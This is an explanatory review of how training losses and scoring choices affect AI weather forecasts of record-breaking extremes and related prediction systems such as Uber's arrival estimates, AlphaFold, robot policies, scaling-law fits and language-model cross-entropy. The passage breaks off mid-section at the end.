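The study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all days, most of the AI models had lower errors than HRES. On record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had a lower RMSE than the AI models at nearly all lead times, and the gap was largest at short lead times. The pattern was the same in 2018.

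The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if a soft cap held their predictions near the most extreme value in the training data. The predictions of some neural networks level off in a similar way outside their training range, but the pattern here could have another explanation.

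### Why an ideal forecast looks too mild on record days

Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The best forecast under both losses is 38°C, and its errors average zero over many such days. The table shows what happens if we look only at the hottest outcomes.

| Days included | Share of all days | Average outcome | Average error of the 38°C forecast |
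|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 | 0 |
| Above 40°C | 16% | 41.1 | −3.1 |
| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7 | −4.7 |
| Above 44°C | 0.13% | 44.6 | −6.6 |

Selecting only record days leaves the forecast unchanged but discards the cooler outcomes that balanced the hot ones. If the old record is 40°C, the error also grows almost linearly with the margin above it, as in the AI models, even though nothing caps the forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for fixed forecast information, an ideal mean forecast is too low on average for any group of outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces this error. The AI models may still have a soft cap, but a growing error on record days is not enough to show it.

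Scoring only the days on which an extreme occurred also creates a bad incentive. In the example, a forecaster judged on squared error over record days alone should forecast 41.1°C every time, even though 84% of the days in the example set no record. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues discussed it and, as a check, compared errors using only cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES again had the smaller errors.

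Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was never like for like. An AI model trained on squared error estimates an average over possible futures, which smooths out extremes, while HRES computes one possible future and can reach them. (Pangu-Weather and Aurora target the median, but the same objection applies.)

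This explains why HRES predicts more of the records, but not why its errors on them are smaller. A physics model that picked one outcome at random from the distribution above would exceed 40°C on 16% of record days, whereas the mean forecast never does. But its average forecast on those days would still be 38°C, and its mean squared error would be 14.1, compared with 10.1 for the mean forecast. To have smaller errors, HRES must have forecast high temperatures too often, had better information, or had an advantage in the data used to score it.

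Wessel and colleagues' own figures support this. They compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based runs from slightly different starting states. On record-breaking heat, HRES was above that average in more than 80% of cases, while a run picked at random would be above it in only about half. HRES used a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022, which may have given it local detail the ensemble lacked.

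### Counting the false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined how often each model predicted records that did not occur. The team, which included the lead author of the original study, used forecasts from 2022 for 1 to 10 days ahead and kept the 1979–2017 record levels. They scored every model against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts each forecast.

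HRES missed 47% of the heat records, GraphCast 70%, Aurora 73% and Pangu-Weather 82%. But HRES also forecast heat records about 1.5 times as often as they occurred. The next table shows the published rates as records caught and false alarms per 100 records observed.

| Model | Training loss | Heat: caught / false alarms | Cold: caught / false alarms | Wind: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
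| HRES | None | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | Squared error | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Aurora | Absolute error | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | Absolute error | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |

Which model is best depends on how much harm a missed record does compared with a false alarm. For heat, HRES catches 26 more records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A health service that opens cooling centres may well judge that it does, while a utility that shuts down equipment at each warning may not.

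When Biegert and colleagues scored only the record days, they reproduced the original finding. They then used Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error, which includes every case but counts only the part of each error beyond the record. Under this score the ranking reversed, and HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. False alarms made up 65% to 86% of its total.

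That score is not neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a mirror-image miss. Suppose the record is 40°C. A miss could be a forecast of 39 when the outcome is 41, and the mirror-image false alarm is a forecast of 41 when the outcome is 39. Both squared errors are 4. As we move from the outcome to the forecast, the first degree adds 1 to the squared error and the second adds 3. The score counts only the part above the record, which is the first degree for the miss and the second for the false alarm, so the miss scores 1 and the false alarm scores 3. Under absolute error each degree adds 1, so the same construction would treat the two mistakes equally.

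A user could issue a warning whenever an AI forecast comes within a degree of the record, even if it does not cross it. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach by shifting the forecasts up and down and recording how many records each model predicted and how many of its warnings were right. HRES did better across the whole range of shifts. However, they scored HRES against ECMWF's analysis and the main AI versions against ERA5. Both choices are common practice, but the two datasets often show different records.

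### Two versions of the weather

For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, using the same record levels. Only 317,268 cases were in both. The operational analysis uses a finer grid and a newer physics model than ERA5, so the two datasets differ most obviously in mountains and along coasts.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated part of the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, changing only the dataset they measured the errors against. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts for the same events, which were records identified from ERA5.

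| Model | Heat, scored on ERA5 (°C) | Heat, scored on ECMWF's analysis (°C) | Wind, scored on ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, scored on ECMWF's analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES goes from clearly worst to clearly best. The same reversal occurs for cold records. The heat reversal persists when both HRES and the AI model had forecast a record, so selecting observed extremes is not the cause. The AI models' heat errors barely change with the dataset, but HRES's heat error falls by more than half on ECMWF's analysis, which shares a physics model with HRES.

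For observed wind records, however, HRES had the smallest errors regardless of which datasets were used to select the events and measure the errors. Part of the reason may be that AI models usually forecast the eastward and northward components of the wind, from which users calculate its speed. If a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the west or from the south, averaging each component gives a speed of only 14 m/s. Temperature forecasts don't have this problem because temperature has no direction.

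### Scoring and training on a whole distribution

A single number cannot tell the user that a mild day is most likely but a record is possible. An ensemble can, because some of its members may break the record even if their average does not. The usual score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, give one form of it as

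CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average absolute error of the draws. The second gives credit for spread. Without it, the best ensemble would put every member at the median.

If the four members of an ensemble predict 36, 38, 40 and 42°C and the outcome is 41°C, their average absolute error is 2.5. The average distance between two members drawn at random, with repeats allowed, is also 2.5. The CRPS subtracts half of that distance from the average error, which gives 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. A single forecast of 39 scores its absolute error, 2. If the outcome is 39 instead, the single forecast scores 0 and the ensemble 0.75. The spread therefore worsens the score on ordinary days and improves it when the outcome is unusual. On average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution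 of outcomes.

To focus on records, evaluators replace every value below the record with the record, then compute the CRPS. With a record of 40°C, the ensemble members become 40, 40, 40 and 42. If the outcome is 41, the ensemble scores 0.625, compared with 1 for the single forecast. If no record occurs, the ensemble scores 0.125, a small penalty for the one member that predicted a record. The score penalizes both misses and false alarms, and evaluators don't have to select days by their outcomes.

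A developer can also train on CRPS. Once an outcome lies beyond every ensemble member, the score rises by one unit for each further unit of distance, as absolute error does, so an extreme outcome has a limited effect on each member. But a model minimizes expected CRPS by predicting the whole distribution, including its tails, whereas it minimizes expected absolute error by predicting only the median. A loss can therefore limit the effect of large residuals and still train a model to predict rare outcomes, if the model can predict more than one number.

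The June 2026 study by Biegert, Allen and colleagues used CRPS to measure how much information a point forecast contains. For each model, grid cell and lead time, they converted the 2020 forecasts into the best-fitting distributions, requiring that a higher forecast give a distribution shifted upwards. This method does not penalise a model for being consistently too mild if its forecasts still rise when an extreme is more likely. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings, ahead of HRES, and the ranking changed little even at record levels. They fitted the distributions to the same data they used for evaluation, so the results show the best a correction could achieve, and an operational correction would probably do worse.

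### AI ensembles on record-breaking weather

In October 2026, several groups tested AI ensembles directly. Wessel and colleagues used two operational systems to study heat over land in 2022. WeatherNext 2 was trained to minimise CRPS. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, is a diffusion model. It learns to turn random noise into possible weather states, so it can produce as many different forecasts as the user wants.

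The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome, coded as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

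A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, about the same as the AI systems' share. Much of the ensemble's deficit on that measure therefore came from bias and too little spread, which a forecaster could correct. But the correction improved the Brier score by only 14%, so the AI systems were still better at identifying the days when records were likely.

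These results used ECMWF's analysis as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth instead, the operational AI systems were much closer to the physics ensemble, and the physics ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI forecasts' Brier scores for record heat were 7–10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 16–19% better at 84 hours. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than any AI ensemble member had forecast.

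Van Velthoven and colleagues also examined record cold and wind. They tested four AI ensembles on a 1.5-degree grid, using ERA5 as the truth and records from 1979 to 2021. The table shows how much lower each AI ensemble's record-focused CRPS was than the physics ensemble's. Negative numbers mean the AI ensemble did worse.

| Record type | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four systems | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
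| Cold, all four systems | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
| Wind, three larger systems | 16% to 19% | Smaller, but still positive |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | −29% | Negative |

GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast with a coarser grid, so its poor wind results may not apply to the full model. But two of the larger systems, including WeatherNext 2, also did about 5% worse than the physics ensemble in ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond the old record.

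The improvement for heat came largely from days without a record. For WeatherNext 2's forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of the improvement came from those days. On record days, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but someone who reads only the overall score might think the system was better at predicting the heatwaves that happened. The evidence is stronger for cold far beyond the old record, where WeatherNext 2's score on the events that occurred was about half the physics ensemble's (0.38 compared with 0.74, where lower is better).

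The advantage for heat grew at higher thresholds, reaching 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. Only 28 observed cases were that extreme, though, and some may be the same event counted in neighbouring cells. The physics ensemble also predicted about eight times as many of these cases as ERA5 contained, so its errors account for part of the AI systems' lead. When the researchers switched to ECMWF's analysis, the three systems trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics ensemble on heat just beyond the record, but most of them beat it at higher thresholds.

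The AI ensembles predict a tropical cyclone's path better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared location forecasts for 41 storms in 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the physics ensemble on about 90% of them. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physics ensemble's average was within 10% of the reference.

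The training data may partly explain the weak winds. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, and both AI systems produced storms of about ERA5's intensity even though their developers had later fine-tuned them on ECMWF analyses, in which storms are stronger. Changing the loss cannot make up for wind speeds that are missing from the training targets.

### Squared error against absolute error

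In the 2022 comparison by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast forecast 60 heat records for every 100 that occurred, while Aurora forecast 38 and Pangu-Weather 37. GraphCast also forecast more cold and wind records than either of them. These results at first seem to confirm the prediction about means and medians.

But the versions in that comparison were trained on different data. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned it on ECMWF's analyses, the same kind of data the forecasts were later scored against, and Pangu-Weather's developers had not. ECMWF's analysis contains many more wind and cold records than ERA5, so a model trained only on ERA5 would probably miss many of them whatever its loss.

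The 2020 comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather without this fine-tuning, and the difference nearly disappeared. Two days ahead, measured against ERA5, GraphCast caught 34.0% of heat records and Pangu-Weather caught 37.2%. The figures were 31.7% and 30.5% for cold records, and 21.9% and 21.5% for wind records. At ten days, Pangu-Weather, which was trained on absolute error, forecast about twice as many heat and wind records as GraphCast, the opposite of what we would expect from its loss. GraphCast still forecast more cold records.

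How far ahead each network learned to predict may matter more than the loss. Pangu-Weather reaches ten days by chaining forecasts of at most 24 hours. The weather one day ahead is fairly certain, so its mean and median can both be extreme, and the chain can preserve a strong storm. The resulting ten-day forecast is generally not the median of the possible weather on that day. A network that learns to predict many days at once must average over more possible futures. FuXi, which uses a separately tuned network for days 5 to 10, forecast 1,096 wind records at two days and only 38 at ten, while Pangu-Weather's count rose slightly, from 1,344 to 1,452.

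Aurora and Pangu-Weather were trained on the same loss but can also differ greatly. In 2022 Aurora correctly forecast 35% of cold records, GraphCast 30% and Pangu-Weather 6%. Converting each model's forecasts into distributions largely removes the difference between a mean and a median target, but even then Pangu-Weather generally did worst on records, while Aurora did best on record heat at ten days.

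One result does look like an effect of the loss. For wind speed more than a week ahead, GraphCast had the lowest mean squared error over all days, but Aurora scored better once both models' forecasts were converted into distributions. Training on squared error should give a model this kind of advantage when forecasts are scored by squared error, outcomes are skewed and the future is uncertain. However, the result concerns ordinary weather, and other differences between the two models could also have produced it.

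The evidence is better for a difference between training on single values and training on distributions. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the loss is the most important design choice in an AI weather system. Seven models trained on squared error, from five families of network designs, lost fine detail in a similar way, while three models trained to represent a distribution did not. Training in stages makes it hard to attribute a model's results to one loss. U-Cast, one of the four ensembles that beat the physics ensemble on record heat and cold, was trained first on absolute error and then on CRPS. Another of the four, ArchesWeatherGen, builds its ensemble on a network trained with squared error, and its results were similar.

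None of these studies trained the same network on the same weather data twice, changing only the loss from squared to absolute error. That experiment would also need to use the same training horizon and fine-tuning for both versions, and score both on all days against the same dataset. Without it, the weather results cannot show which loss produces better forecasts in unprecedented conditions.

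## Why do deployed prediction systems use the losses they use?

None of the weather studies changed only the loss, but developers in some other fields have, and many more have explained their choice of loss. Most of their reasons concern faulty data, a difference in harm between predicting too high and too low, easier optimisation, inputs with several valid answers, or the metric that users care about. The developers seldom mention inputs unlike the training data.

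### Two losses at Uber

When someone requests an Uber, a routing engine picks a route and adds up the expected times for its road segments. A neural network then corrects the total. Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues (2022), in *DeeprETA*, describe a version of this network that used an asymmetric Huber loss. If r is the actual time minus the predicted time and h is the ordinary Huber loss with threshold δ, the loss is

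(1 − ω) h(r) if r ≥ 0 (the trip took at least as long as predicted)

ω h(r) if r < 0 (the trip was quicker)

where ω lies between 0 and 1. With ω = 0.25, a late arrival costs three times as much as an equally early one. For the earlier delivery times of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 114 minutes, with δ = 3, this moves the best constant prediction from 12.25 minutes to 14.

Hu and colleagues give three reasons for this loss. It is less sensitive to outliers, it reflects that customers mind lateness more than earliness, and its two settings let Uber balance several metrics. Fares depend on the mean error, while food delivery also needs a low 95th-percentile error. They chose not to predict the logarithm of the time, a common treatment for skewed data, because converting back can produce extreme values. For example, overestimating the natural log by 1 turns 40 minutes into 109.

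The team also removed all trips longer than two hours from the dataset, so the loss was exposed only to outliers among shorter trips, and the test results don't cover longer ones. DeeprETA reduced the routing engine's mean absolute error by 7.8%, compared with 5.1% for XGBoost, but none of the published comparisons isolates the effect of the loss.

DoorDash's arrival estimates were poor for unexpectedly long deliveries. To predict those deliveries better, its engineers introduced a custom loss, along with real-time signals and new input features.

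Uber's newer traffic model, DeepETT, forecasts the travel time for each road segment and uses squared error. Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal (2026), in *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer*, explain that routing needs expected times. A route's mean time is the sum of its segments' mean times, but this does not generally hold for medians. Suppose each of ten segments independently takes 1 minute with probability 0.8 and 6 minutes with probability 0.2. The segment medians add up to 10 minutes, but the route takes 10 minutes only 11% of the time. The route's mean and median are both 20 minutes, the sum of the segment means.

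Uber judges its predictions for whole trips by absolute error, and Cirit and colleagues warn that this error can increase while the squared error on segments decreases. If a model's errors on ten segments alternate between 3 seconds too long and 3 seconds too short, the MSE is 9, but the errors cancel out and the trip error is zero. A model that is 1 second too long on every segment has an MSE of 1 and a trip error of 10 seconds.

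In deployment, DeepETT was well calibrated just after each weekly retraining, but over the following week its forecasts became consistently too high or too low, by amounts that varied with the city and time of day. This made models that used its forecasts less accurate. Uber kept the squared-error loss and added a step that continually compares forecasts with the latest observed times and corrects the difference.

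### A capped loss for protein structures

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, uses a loss that stops growing once an error is large enough. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and the network predicts a position and orientation for each one. To compute the loss, the training program lines up one predicted residue with its true counterpart, measures how far every atom then lies from its true position, and repeats this for each residue. If d is one of these distances, its contribution, as written out in *DeepFold*, is

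min(d, 10 Å)

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. As with the truncated squared loss described earlier, an atom beyond the limit has no effect on the parameters.

Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge. One prediction gets each half exactly right but the hinge angle wrong, so lining up a residue in one half leaves every atom in the other half 40 Å out of place. A second prediction puts every atom 6 Å out of place, whichever residue is lined up.

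| Average over all pairs of residue and atom | Halves right, hinge wrong | Everything 6 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 800 | 36 |
| Distance | 20 | 6 |
| Distance capped at 10 Å | 5 | 6 |

Only the capped loss favours the first prediction, which would be far more useful to someone studying one half of the protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives a matching reason for the loss, which is that it strongly favours atoms that are correct relative to nearby residues and so gets the interactions between side chains right. The cap would also limit the harm from a faulty experimental structure, but the paper does not give this as a reason. *DeepFold* goes further in favouring local accuracy by multiplying the loss by about 2.5 for residues close together and 1.5 for those far apart.

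The cap in AlphaFold 2 limits the effect of large-scale errors on training, but a cap can also limit the effect of small-scale ones. The antibody model in *Fast, accurate antibody structure prediction from deep learning* uses squared error for the atoms' coordinates and adds a capped penalty for wrong bond lengths. While the bond lengths are badly wrong, this penalty is constant, so the model can learn the overall arrangement first.

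AlphaFold 3 replaced the part of the network that used residue positions and orientations with a diffusion model, which learns to recover true atom coordinates from noisy ones. Abramson, Adler and colleagues wanted one method that could also handle DNA, drugs and other molecules that are not chains of amino acids (*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024). A diffusion model also produces a distribution of answers. When the position of a group of atoms is uncertain, each sample can still have a sharp and chemically plausible local structure, whereas an average over the possible positions would be blurred. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* describes the full training loss as a mixture of diffusion, structural and confidence terms, so calling it "squared" or "absolute" would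 leave out most of the design.

The change caused AlphaFold 3 to sometimes invent neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by adding training examples predicted by an earlier AlphaFold model, whose predictions show these regions as long, loose loops. Predicting a distribution of answers also doesn't guarantee that every valid answer appears. Some proteins are open on their own and closed when a drug binds to them, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases.

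### Robots trained on absolute error

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually train it to imitate human demonstrations. OpenVLA, one such model, originally divided each movement into 256 steps and predicted them one at a time with cross-entropy, as a language model predicts words. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared this with two methods that predict movements as continuous numbers. One minimises the mean absolute error

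average of |a − π(o)|

where o is what the robot observes, a is the demonstrated action and π(o) is the predicted one. The other is a diffusion model that refines a random action over 50 steps. The table shows the results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Version of OpenVLA | Success, all tasks (%) | Success, long tasks (%) | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5 | 53.7 | 4.2 |
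| Discrete steps, eight actions predicted at once | 90.2 | 86.5 | 108.8 |
| Diffusion, eight actions at once | 95.4 | 91.1 | 4.2 |
| Absolute error, eight actions at once | 95.3 | 90.7 | 109.7 |

Kim and colleagues found absolute error and diffusion equally successful, but chose absolute error for OpenVLA-OFT because it trained faster and ran about 26 times as fast as 50-step diffusion. With five steps, diffusion reached 35 actions per second and still succeeded on 90% of the long tasks. The largest improvement came from predicting several actions at once, which is unrelated to the loss.

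They also suggest that absolute error may smooth out noise in the demonstrations, because it leads to the median action. But they had removed failed demonstrations, and the remaining ones used a consistent strategy for each task, so the data contained few of the cases in which the methods should differ.

### Several valid actions

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle by moving 10 cm to the left or to the right, and half of the demonstrations do each. Minimizing squared error gives the average, which sends the robot straight into the obstacle. Every position from 10 cm left to 10 cm right minimizes absolute error equally well, but if a small majority of the demonstrations went left, only the left position would minimize it. Absolute error can still fail when an action has several components, because the median applies to each component separately. If three equally common actions are (1, 0,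 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every component is 0, and the robot stands still.

Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, is the usual alternative. Of the three robot systems described in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), X-VLA and SmolVLA use it, while OpenVLA-OFT uses absolute error. Training draws random noise z and a time t between 0 and 1, mixes the noise with a demonstrated action,

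I = ta + (1 − t)z

and minimises the squared error

‖b(I, t, o) − (a − z)‖²

where b is the network's estimate of the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the robot starts from noise and follows b in small steps.

A network trained with this squared-error loss can produce both the left and the right action because it also receives the partly formed action I as input. Let the two actions be −1 and +1, and let z follow a standard normal distribution. If I = 0.1 at t = 0.1, the average action consistent with it is 0.01, so the two actions are still almost equally likely. The average is 0.76 if I = 0.5 at t = 0.5, and almost exactly 1 if I = 0.9 at t = 0.9. The network still learns averages, but by the end each average includes only one of the two actions.

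Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested whether this explains the success of flow matching. They compared it with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Flow matching did more than 5% better on only a handful, mostly tasks that demand high precision. The network design often mattered more than the choice of method. On Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, the best regression policy succeeded 40%, 52% and 68% of the time with three different designs, and flow matching succeeded 68%, 86% and 84% of the time with the same designs.

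They then fine-tuned π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, with different losses.

| Loss | Average success on four LIBERO suites (%) | Success on the long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 90.6 | 78.0 |
| Absolute error | 85.4 | 62.4 |
| Flow matching | 92.5 | 81.6 |

Absolute error did worst here, although it had matched diffusion on OpenVLA. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different base models, and Pan and colleagues trained one model on 130 tasks while Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each group of ten. In another test by Pan and colleagues, the better loss varied by task. With one of the smaller networks, switching from squared to absolute error raised the best success rate of regression from 66% to 84% on one task and lowered it from 73% to 71% on another. Making the same switch inside flow matching changed the best rates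 by at most two percentage points.

Flow matching's advantage over regression on precise tasks does not seem to come mainly from situations that have several valid actions. When Pan and colleagues drew many actions for the same situation, the actions formed a single cluster, and replacing a random draw with the average of 64 draws lowered success by only 2 to 4 percentage points. When they replaced the human demonstrations of Tool-Hang with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, flow matching still beat regression, by 72% to 64%. It had won by 78% to 58% with the human demonstrations, so varied human behaviour may explain part of the advantage.

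A simpler policy performed as well as flow matching without learning a distribution over actions. It is trained with squared error to predict an action, which it then refines once. It learns the refinement step from demonstrated actions with added noise. Neither the noise nor the second step helped on its own.

Prediction error on held-out demonstrations was a poor guide to how often a policy succeeded. With one network design, flow matching succeeded on 68% of Tool-Hang attempts and regression on 18%, although flow matching had slightly higher squared error (0.089 compared with 0.084). Held-out demonstrations contain situations that human experts reached, but a robot's own small errors take it into other situations, where further errors build up. Pan and colleagues found that flow matching and the simpler two-step policy stayed closer to plausible actions in those situations, but could not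 explain why. This is one of the few cases in which researchers connect a training objective to distribution shift.

### Forecasting series the model has never seen

Many recent forecasting models predict several quantiles of each future value instead of one number. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that quantiles describe the range of possible outcomes. For a quantile q, the loss is

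qr if r ≥ 0

(1 − q)|r| if r < 0

At q = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error. At q = 0.9, it penalizes each unit of underprediction nine times as much as each unit of overprediction.

Google's TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and uses the median as its single best forecast. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) points out that the widest range these quantiles can give should contain only 80% of outcomes. If a product sells nothing on 92% of days and 50 units on the rest, all nine correct quantiles are zero, even though average sales are 4 units a day. To plan for the rare days, a planner would need a higher quantile or the mean.

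Distribution shift is a main argument for using these models, but it is not central to the choice of loss. Developers of older forecasting models had to refit them to each dataset, and again when the data changed, according to *t0* (2026), a report on another forecaster. The new models instead learn from a large and varied collection of series, then forecast unfamiliar series from their recent values. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses a loss over several quantiles and tests strictly for this ability, keeping the parameters frozen and allowing no overlap between the test series and the training data.

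### Predicting larger training runs

Developers of language models use small training runs to predict how well a much larger one will do. These forecasts, known as scaling laws, are deliberately for cases outside the data. The best-known version comes from the 2022 paper in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the language model Chinchilla. It predicts the model's final loss, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, D:

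L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann's team estimated the five constants by minimising the Huber loss of log(predicted L) − log(actual L), with a threshold of 0.001. This threshold corresponds to an error of about 0.1%, so a run that misses the curve by 5% has no more influence on the fit than one that misses by 0.1%. For most purposes, the fit resembles one with absolute error. The team reported that robustness to outliers was important for predicting held-out runs. With larger thresholds, the curve fitted the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

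*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) repeated the fit on data reconstructed from the original paper, with the same loss and threshold, and obtained different constants. The difference matters for planning. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and the formula gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute when N is proportional to compute^(β/(α + β)). The last two columns show what each fit recommends for a compute budget 1,000 times as large.

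| Fit | E | α | β | Increase in parameters | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 23 times | 44 times |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 35 times | 29 times |

Using a robust loss did not prevent this disagreement, and the loss cannot have caused it, since both fits used the same one.

The method is still standard. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls it widely used, and *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) applies it in a different field while noting the dispute over the original constants. The search for the best constants can stop at a poor local minimum, so the original procedure starts from 4,500 points and keeps the best result. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses the same threshold with 324 starting points for its basic formula. In an extended version of that formula,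 any large value of one constant fits the data equally well, and a different loss would not provide the information needed to determine that constant.

In other data, a robust loss could hide evidence that the true curve bends at large scale. The first sign of a bend would be a consistent error in the few largest runs. Huber loss limits how much each run can influence the fit, so the many small runs could outweigh them. Squared error would give these badly fitted runs more influence, but it would do the same for a single run that failed because of a software fault.

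### How the reasons compare with the evidence

| Reason for the loss | Where developers give it | What comparisons of losses found |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or extreme data | DeeprETA, the Chinchilla fit, possibly OpenVLA-OFT | In the Chinchilla fit, larger Huber thresholds predicted large runs poorly; no published comparison for DeeprETA |
| Unequal costs | DeeprETA | No published comparison |
| Faster or easier training | OpenVLA-OFT, the antibody model | On OpenVLA, absolute error matched diffusion and ran faster |
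| Several valid answers | Flow-matching robots, AlphaFold 3, quantile forecasters | Flow matching did better on a few precise robot tasks, mostly for other reasons |
| The metric or later use | DeeprETA, DeepETT | No published comparison |

AlphaFold 2's cap reflects a judgement about which errors matter, as the Bureau of Meteorology's choice of Huber loss did. The cap does not fit neatly into any row of the table.

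These developers rarely use "distribution shift" to mean rare and extreme inputs. Hu and colleagues use the term for differences between kinds of trip, such as driving to a restaurant and driving to a passenger. Uber's later team recalibrated to handle drift, and the forecasting teams rely on varied training data. The Chinchilla fit is the clearest case of developers linking a robust loss to prediction outside the data, because Hoffmann's team found that a less robust version did worse on larger runs.

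Published formulas can also omit the settings that determine how a loss behaves. Hu and colleagues do not give the values of δ and ω that Uber used, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight a very late trip received. They also listed loss functions among their planned improvements, and Uber may have changed the formula since 2022. Many companies publish no training objective for the systems they run, and those that do seldom report the losses they tried and rejected.

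## What happens when language models are trained to discount surprising tokens?

Several research teams have published a comparison that most companies leave out, in which they fine-tuned the same language model on the same text with different losses. The losses differed in how much weight they gave to tokens the model had assigned a low probability. Such a token may be an error in the training text or something the model has yet to learn.

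### How cross-entropy treats an unlikely token

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers usually minimise the average loss twice, first in pretraining, on trillions of tokens of general text, and then in supervised fine-tuning, on a much smaller set of example answers.

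Squared or absolute error would make no sense for token numbers, because the numbering is arbitrary. A vocabulary might list "river" as number 9,000 and "spoon" as number 9,001, but "spoon" is not a nearly correct prediction when the answer is "river", and the mean of two token numbers is the number of an unrelated token.

Cross-entropy grows without limit as p, the probability the model assigns to the correct token, falls to zero. But its derivative with respect to that token's score (logit) is p − 1, so the gradient on that score never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

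| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Pull on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | Almost 1 |

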